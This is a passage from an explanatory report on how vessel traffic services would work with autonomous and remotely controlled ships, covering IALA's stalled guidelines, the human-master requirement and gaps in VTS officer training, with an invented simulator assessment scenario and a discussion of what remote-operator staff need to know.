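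The second demand is that a message should have the same meaning and intent for every ship, whether the VTS sends it by voice, data or both. This is a sensible goal, but IALA's own clearance format does not fully meet it. A master can refuse an instruction by radio with "I cannot", but the clearance specification, also from December 2024, has no status for a ship to refuse. The VTS committee worked on both texts but did not make them consistent on this point.

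The third demand concerns management. VTS centres would need systems and procedures to handle voice calls, data messages and several ROCs at once. The ships would need to communicate by both voice and data, so a MASS without a crew would need either a remote operator or software to answer the radio.

Some of the working draft's wording became weaker before it reached the Council. The earlier text required the VTS to know which ROC was in command at any time. The corresponding item in the later text requires the VTS to know only when more than one ROC may control a ship, although the text still requires a display of who is in command. The committee also dropped the requirement to know a ship's degree of autonomy.

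The final draft also omits a passage from IALA's working draft, which had said that VTS operators should be trained to manage emergencies requiring "immediate human judgment". The passage was in square brackets, which committees normally use for text they have not agreed. The final draft says only that providers should consider whether their emergency procedures reflect the mix of ships. The documents do not explain the deletion. Members may have rejected the idea or thought that training belonged in another guideline.

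Even if the Council had approved the draft, VTS providers would not have had to follow it. IALA described its contents as "additional desirable practices", which a provider could ignore and still claim to comply with the related recommendation.

### The refusal and what followed

The Council declined to approve the guideline because some members wanted a single guideline on MASS, with annexes, instead of a separate one from each committee. It sent the draft back for more work, after which IALA's policy panel and its task force on MASS would review it. The panel asked for a pause in all work on MASS until IALA had agreed on an overall recommendation. The VTS committee suspended its work on the subject in March 2025, four years after starting it.

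The committee recorded its concern and stated that the objections were to "formalities", not to the content. The refused draft was the committee's own, but the Council's proposed remedy, a different arrangement of the documents, supports this account. The refusal is therefore weak evidence against the draft's demands, though it does mean that nobody can cite the draft as IALA's agreed position.

The committee still saw a "critical need" for guidance, according to IALA's note, and began a new text at the same meeting. The text covers interaction between VTS and "participating ships" in general, and is meant to help providers plan changes to their procedures and decide what their decision-support software must do. Leaving autonomous ships out of the title allowed the committee to continue working on much of the same subject during the pause.

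In June 2026, IALA issued guideline G1199 on digital VTS communications. The 2024 working draft mentioned that a guideline on this subject was being prepared and would describe the exchange of voyage plans, route advice and traffic clearances. Crewed ships need these services too, so the work did not depend on an agreement about MASS. A separate guideline on what MASS mean for coastal states is still a draft.

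The VTS committee received two further papers for its September 2026 meeting, one from the Korea Coast Guard on MASS policy and a Chinese proposal on AI in VTS. The Chinese proposal concerns the VTS side of the exchange, which the MASS Code leaves out because IMO regulates the software on the ship and in the ROC but not in the VTS centre. A paper from one member shows what that country wants to discuss, and is evidence of consensus only if the other members adopt it.

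### Who has to be human

The Code requires a human master for every MASS. Under IALA's two main texts, a VTS should know who is in command of each ship, although the discussion paper allows for an automated system on board to be in command. The three texts also differ on what else people must do.

| | MASS Code (2026) | Discussion paper (2022) | Draft guideline (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Adopted, voluntary | Working paper | Not approved |
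| Person responsible for the ship | Always a human master | Possibly no person in direct command of a fully autonomous ship | Master on board or elsewhere |
| Required human approval | Master approves the voyage plan and changes to it | None specified | None specified |
| Role of the VTS | Third party | May have an autonomous ship's control centre take over | Exchanges voice and data with ships and ROCs |
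| VTS officer required in each exchange | No such rule in the provisions on oversight | No | No |

The draft guideline explicitly covers communication between systems, and between systems and people. It describes what "VTS" must be able to do, and a centre could meet several of these requirements with software alone. For example, if the *Cedar* asked for a new route, the VTS software could propose one and the master in the ROC could approve it. The exchange would have a human in the loop, but no VTS officer would have considered how the new route affected the *Birch*.

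IALA's committee may have assumed an officer would be present, since its texts also refer to VTS personnel who use decision-support tools. The lack of a requirement therefore does not mean the committee decided that officers are unnecessary. But supporters of a mandatory human role in VTS cannot claim that the IMO or IALA has endorsed one.

Governments can set their own rules without waiting for either organisation. During the debate on the Code, one state reiterated its right to regulate the entry of MASS into its waters, and IALA recognises in its draft that some countries may not allow unmanned ships into VTS areas. A government could require, as a condition of port entry, that a VTS officer approve every clearance for a MASS. If a neighbouring country permitted automatic clearances, the *Cedar* would have to allow time for an officer's decision only in the first country's ports.

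## How VTS officers would need to be trained and certified

A government that requires a VTS officer to approve every clearance for a MASS needs officers who can recognise a wrong clearance. Today's officers have trained to deal with crews. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 434 (M+F) Amendment 2 Navigation* traces their training standard to a resolution attached to STCW, the international convention on seafarers' training. The resolution called for international provisions on training maritime pilots and VTS staff, and IALA responded with a recommendation and a set of model courses.

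### From applicant to certified officer

Under IMO's 2021 resolution on VTS, as described by AMSA, officers are considered competent only after they complete approved general training and then on-the-job training at the centre that employs them. They also need appropriate certification, and must undergo periodic assessments and revalidation training to maintain their competence. IALA describes this process in guideline G1156, *Recruitment, Training and Certification of VTS Personnel*, revised in December 2025. The training content comes from the five model courses of the C0103 series.

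| Step | IALA document | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | G1156 and G1200 | VTS provider, the body that runs the centre |
| Operator course | C0103-1 | Accredited school |
| On-the-job training | C0103-3 | The centre, with an instructor trained under C0103-4 |
| Renewal | C0103-5 | VTS provider, which has to set up the process |
| Promotion to supervisor | C0103-2 | Accredited school |

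**Recruitment.** The UK entry standard for the operator course is a certificate as a ship's watchkeeping officer or an equivalent. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MIN 554 (M) Amendment 7* advises applicants without a marine background to ask the school which prior learning it requires. In 2022, one British college ran a three-week course in nautical knowledge and a one-week radar course just before its operator course.

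IALA's guideline G1200, issued in June 2026, covers the personal attributes a centre should look for in recruits. The draft, *Assessing candidates' personal attributes for VTS operator recruitment*, lists aptitude and personality tests, an interview, a VTS simulation, and tests of working memory and of accuracy under time pressure. These methods suit hiring for work on a busy radio channel. A centre hiring people to supervise software might add a test of sustained attention, in which candidates read automated messages for an hour and have to find the few that are wrong.

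IALA's *VTS Training* (2023) gives a range of hours for each of the operator course's seven modules. The levels in the last column come from a summary by Janssen, Baldauf and Claresta.

| Module | Lectures (hours) | Exercises and simulation (hours) | Competence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication, coordination and interaction | 17–29 | 37–52 | 3–4 |
| Legal framework | 7–14 | 6–11 | 1–3 |
| Provision of VTS | 19–29 | 39–49 | 2–3 |
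| Nautical knowledge | 23–44 | 16–31 | 1–3 |
| Equipment | 8–15 | 3–6 | 2–4 |
| Human factors | 5–10 | 3–6 | 2 |
| Emergency situations | 7–12 | 8–13 | 2–4 |

The whole course takes 198 to 321 hours, or about six to nine weeks at 35 hours a week, and more than half of it is exercises. IALA's scale of competence has five levels. Level 1 is routine work under supervision. At level 2 an officer can apply what the course has taught, at level 3 analyse and compare, and at level 4 interpret a new situation and resolve it. Level 5 is senior professional work in unpredictable situations.

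**Accreditation and certificates.** IALA writes the five courses but leaves the teaching to accredited schools, and its own academy currently delivers none of them. In each country, a competent authority (the government body responsible for VTS) accredits the schools under IALA's guideline G1014 and approves each course they offer. In Australia, for example, AMSA accredits the schools, and the school awards the operator certificate. By 2023, IALA's register of accredited training covered 23 countries.

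The course certificate does not qualify its holder to stand a watch alone. The trainee still has to learn the local waters, rules and equipment through on-the-job training at the centre. This training has seven modules, which are largely the same as those of the operator course, except that local knowledge replaces nautical knowledge. In Australia, according to AMSA's *Qualifications and training for VTS personnel*, the assessor should hold either a national qualification in training and assessment or the certificate from IALA's instructor course.

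G1156, as quoted by AMSA, makes the VTS provider responsible for a revalidation process that keeps officers competent. IALA issued revised versions of G1156 and the renewal course, C0103-5, on the same day in December 2025.

That day, IALA also issued guideline G1195, on testing officers' English communication. According to the draft, which the Korea Coast Guard submitted to the committee, testing how officers use standard phrases and message structure shows where they need to improve. Such a test matters more for mixed exchanges, because speech software that expects the standard phrases may fail on wording that a human watchkeeper would understand.

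Guideline G1201, on remote training, followed in June 2026. The VTS committee took about two years to produce it. Carson-Jackson's *Report of the Intersessional task group activity on the development of G-####* dates the start of the work to a session in early 2024. The draft, IALA's *Guideline Remote Training in VTS* (2025), accepts both live teaching and self-paced study. Remote training has an unusual advantage here because ROC operators work at a different site from VTS officers. An operator could join an exercise from the ROC's own desk, with the delays and displays that a VTS officer would have to deal with in service.

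### Officers who may never have been to sea

The training VTS officers receive can differ from the written requirements. Janssen, Baldauf and Claresta visited VTS centres on the North and Baltic Seas for their study *From Ship to Shore* (2023), where they joined watches and collected questionnaires and interviews from 22 officers of three nationalities. Most of the officers were former seafarers, 18 held a nautical licence under STCW, and more than 70 per cent had spent one to five years as watchkeeping officers.

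The officers considered knowledge of their own area the most important part of training. One officer needed months to learn "Weser-Sprech", the terms used on the river Weser. When asked what had been missing, 55 per cent said that standardised and structured training would have helped. The interviews also suggested that training was still very traditional and covered too little new technology. These officers had trained before IALA's 2022 revision, so the study does not show whether the revised courses have addressed these problems.

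A large majority of respondents rated experience at sea as "very" or "quite" important. They said it helped them understand seafarers' problems, how ships manoeuvre and how close two ships can safely pass. Janssen and colleagues worry that future officers may not have this experience, since some coastal countries already receive fewer applications and the revised courses are flexible about sea time. A school can lengthen the nautical module for a trainee who has never worked on a ship, but the maximum is 75 hours, or about two weeks, whereas most respondents had spent years at sea.

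About 80 per cent of the officers thought professional simulator training and job experience might be an alternative. Janssen and colleagues agree that simulators can teach ship-handling but doubt they can teach the cultural side of life on board. They also suggest virtual reality, which schools already use to teach ice navigation, to give trainees a feel for how a ship moves. A VTS officer could use it to see the traffic from an autonomous ship's position.

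These opinions are weak evidence that sea time makes better VTS officers. Nearly all the respondents had sea time, so they could not compare themselves with colleagues who did not, and people tend to value the route they took. Even if the 22 respondents had been a random sample, the true figure behind "55 per cent" could lie between about 35 and 73 per cent. A school could learn more by giving trainees with and without sea time the same simulator scenarios, and having assessors mark the recordings without knowing which trainees had been to sea.

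Sea time would still be useful to VTS officers who deal with autonomous ships, but some of what it teaches would matter less. An autonomous ship needs as much room to turn as a crewed ship of the same size and design, so knowledge of manoeuvring carries over. Being able to hear that a crew is tired helps less if software answers the call, although most of the other ships will still have crews.

Janssen and colleagues also ran a first simulator exercise with a remotely controlled ship. The officers saw no major difference from a crewed ship, as long as the connection was stable and the remote operator communicated fluently. In Baldauf and colleagues' study, however, officers intervened earlier when a ship was remotely controlled, so officers' accounts after an exercise may not reliably reflect how they acted during it.

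### What the operator course leaves out

In September 2022, the VTS committee approved the revised operator course and its discussion paper on MASS at the same session, so the course probably could not build on the paper. None of the course's seven module titles mentions remote control or autonomy. The following comparison uses the modules and levels in IALA's outline, and individual schools may teach more.

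| Task in a mixed exchange | Course | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identify who commands a ship | Partly covered | Officers learn the master's role, but have no practice in finding out which ROC is in charge |
| Supervise automated messages | Absent | The equipment module deals with tools that officers use, not with software that acts for them |
| Notice a misreading | Partly covered | Officers practise read-backs, but not comparing them with a navigation plan |
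| Move from data to voice | Covered | Voice is the medium in which officers already train |
| Handle a lost link | Partly covered | Emergency training applies to a silent ship, but not to one that is carrying out a programmed fallback |
| Deal with an ROC | Absent | Coordination training is useful, but an ROC can control several ships and hand them over |

The level at which a topic is taught matters as much as the topic. The human factors module, the natural place to teach why people stop checking reliable machines, takes 8 to 16 hours and only goes up to level 2. An officer can pass at that level just by describing the problem. Supervising software requires level 3, because the officer has to compare each suspicious message with the traffic and explain the difference.

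Existing training teaches VTS officers to speak on the radio, but not when to switch from exchanging data to voice. A course could teach a simple rule, such as calling by voice after two rejected proposals.

Little of this appears to be in preparation. The training papers that IALA lists for the committee's September 2026 meeting concern officers' mental health and a fourth edition of G1014, the accreditation guideline. China's AI proposal at that meeting, or its proposal to revise the guideline on decision-support tools, could eventually lead to new course content. If the new edition of G1014 required accredited schools to have simulators that can represent a MASS and its ROC, teachers could also practise these tasks with trainees before the model course changes.

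### An assessment with the right read-back and the wrong time

A useful test of these skills would present a ship that acknowledges an instruction correctly but then acts on a different interpretation of it. The following scenario could run on an ordinary VTS simulator. Its figures are invented, and a real centre would replace them with local stopping distances and reply times.

At 14:02 the *Cedar*, steering itself, is 2.2 nautical miles from the reporting point Delta and moving at 12 knots. The *Birch* will leave its berth at 14:10 and needs the bend beyond Delta clear of other ships. The candidate tells the *Cedar* not to pass Delta until 14:30. The ship's conversation software reads back "one four three zero", but its navigation software has recorded 14:13, which is when the ship will reach Delta if it holds its course and speed.

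No alarm sounds, and the only sign of a problem is that the *Cedar* keeps its speed. This sign is inconclusive, because the ship needs only 0.5 nautical miles to stop and could still obey by stopping late. Repeating the instruction would not help, because the conversation software would give the same correct answer. The candidate has to find out what the navigation software will do, by asking for its current route or by calling the operator in the ROC. An instructor plays the operator and, if asked, reads the planned time from the screen. At 14:04 another ship calls with a routine question, to give the candidate something else to do.

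| Latest time | *Cedar*'s distance to Delta | What the assessor must observe |
|---|---|---|
| 14:05 | 1.6 nautical miles | The candidate checks the *Cedar*'s speed or route against the 14:30 instruction |
| 14:07 | 1.2 nautical miles | The candidate requests the planned time at Delta from the ROC or the navigation system, and does not accept a second read-back instead |
| 14:09 | 0.8 nautical miles | The candidate tells the ROC that the plan is wrong, gives the instruction again with its message marker and obtains a read-back from the operator |
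| 14:10 | 0.6 nautical miles | The candidate holds the *Birch* at its berth |
| 14:12 | Depends on the response | The candidate confirms on radar that the *Cedar* is slowing before releasing the *Birch* |

The ship reaches its last safe stopping point at 14:10:30, so a correction at 14:09 leaves the ROC 90 seconds to act. The assessor should accept the steps in another order, since holding the *Birch* first is a sensible precaution. To pass the first step, the candidate must do something the simulator can log, such as opening the ship's route or measuring its arrival time, because a criterion like "showed good awareness" would let two assessors mark the same performance differently.

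A candidate could pass by distrusting every MASS, so the examination needs a matching scene in which the navigation software has the correct time and the *Cedar* intends to slow down late. The candidate should ask, receive the answer "14:30", and let both ships proceed. Anyone who stops the *Cedar* or still holds the *Birch* after that answer fails the scene, because a centre that treated every autonomous ship this way would delay the whole port.

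One scene is too few, because a candidate who notices only half of such mistakes has an even chance of passing. If candidates must pass at least three of four different scenes, that chance falls to 31 per cent, while someone who notices nine mistakes in ten still passes 95 per cent of the time. Requiring all four would cut the weak candidate's chance to 6 per cent, but would also fail about a third of the strong ones. Each scene should contain a different mistake, or trainees will tell one another what to check.

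### A separate endorsement or a new general course

Some VTS centres will deal with MASS every day before others have seen one. That favours an endorsement, an extra qualification that only some officers would need, over training every officer. An endorsement would be quicker to introduce, and a small harbour would not have to pay for training that its officers might forget before they used it.

Any officer on watch may answer a ship's call, which makes it difficult to train only some of them. If an officer works 36 hours a week and is absent a fifth of the time for leave, illness or training, covering one position all 168 hours of the week takes six people. A centre with three positions and 18 officers would therefore need six with the endorsement to have one always on watch, and would have to pass every MASS to that officer. A centre with one position would have to train all six of its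 officers.

Changing the general course would reach every new officer, but it takes a long time. IALA began its last full review in 2019 and approved the new operator course in 2022, and existing officers would learn the new material only at renewal. On-the-job training is the better place to start because it already differs from port to port. A centre that expects a MASS could teach its officers about that ship's ROC and fallback plan now. Whatever proves useful in several ports could then be added to the general course. An endorsement would make most sense for officers who supervise software that sends clearances, since that duty depends on a centre's own equipment and the centre knows in advance who will have it.

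### Training the officer or changing the screen

Each gap in the course could also be a fault in the system that officers use. An officer needs skill to work out which ROC controls a ship only because the screen does not show it. In the assessment scene, software could compare the time in the *Cedar*'s plan (14:13) with the time in the instruction (14:30) and warn the officer of the mismatch within seconds. A centre would have to install this check only once, whereas every new officer needs training and may forget it over time.

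But the comparison works only for ships that share an up-to-date plan, and many will not share one for years. Officers also need to know what to do when the comparison tool fails or raises false alarms. A centre may leave such a tool unused, as Fedje VTS did with automatic plotting.

A centre can use the scene to decide whether to train its officers further or change the display. If eight out of ten experienced officers miss the wrong time, further training is unlikely to be enough, and the centre should change the display. If only two miss it, the information is available and those two can learn to use it. An authority should not count a certificate as protection against an error that officers have no means of seeing.

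### Voice skills that officers seldom use

If data exchange works well, officers will speak less. Suppose an officer now has 160 spoken exchanges in a watch and 95 per cent of them move to data. Eight will remain, including the urgent and confusing ones, and the officer would no longer have the easy calls that made standard phrases a habit.

Renewal courses may be too infrequent to replace that practice. Janssen and colleagues report that officers usually repeat their simulator and theory courses every two years under national rules, although they describe VTS simulator training in Germany as yearly. How quickly radio skills fade in VTS is unknown. After introducing data clearances, a centre could measure this by giving officers the same short communication test, based on G1195, every three months. It could then schedule practice often enough that officers repeat it before their scores drop.

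Officers could practise in a monthly half-hour exercise instead of spending a week away. For example, the data service could fail with three clearances open, and the officer would have to find out by voice what each ship had recorded as agreed. Janssen and colleagues describe web-based simulators on which trainees in different places handle the same traffic, which would make these exercises inexpensive to run. Alternatively, officers could keep giving some routine clearances by voice in live traffic, which would preserve the habit but give up some of the benefits of data exchange.

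### What ROC staff must know about VTS

Training VTS officers achieves little if the operator in the ROC does not know what an instruction is. The officers in Janssen and colleagues' exercise urgently wanted remote operators to be qualified and experienced navigators. A navigator's certificate would help with ship-handling and the collision regulations, but it would not teach an operator to manage a ship through a data link or to pass on a VTS instruction when command moves to another ROC.

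National rules are still provisional. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Pilot Framework* describes a general route for training and certifying remote operators of MASS. Organisations may adopt it, and the agency intends to revise it after trying it out. The agency's *MGN 703* gives interim information on competence, but only for remotely operated unmanned vessels certified under the British code for workboats. A study published by the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) describes the operator's role as monitoring and supervising the automation and intervening when it malfunctions. This description leaves out talking to the shore, which an operator may have to do while intervening.

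IALA already has two guidelines that could fill part of the gap. G1149 covers VTS training for deck officers, and G1144 is a guide for mariners who use VTS. ROC staff need the same basics, including message markers, read-backs, and the difference between advice and an instruction. They should also be able to tell a VTS at once who is in command, what the navigation software has recorded, and where the ship will go if the link fails.

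Local knowledge is harder to provide. A bridge crew enters one VTS area at a time, whereas a remote operator with four ships may deal with four centres during a watch, each with its own reporting points and phrasing. If a VTS officer takes months to learn the terms used on the Weser, a remote operator cannot learn every port's terms. VTS officers would have to use only standard phrases with an ROC, and the shipping company could limit each operator to a few areas.

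Joint exercises, like those the ASKO project held for VTS staff and its ship control room, can test officers and operators together. In one version, the VTS officer tells the *Cedar* to wait until a set time, and a second ROC takes command a minute later. The outgoing operator passes by including the instruction to wait in the handover. The incoming operator passes by calling the VTS, confirming who is now in command and repeating the set time. The officer passes by asking for that confirmation if the call does not come.
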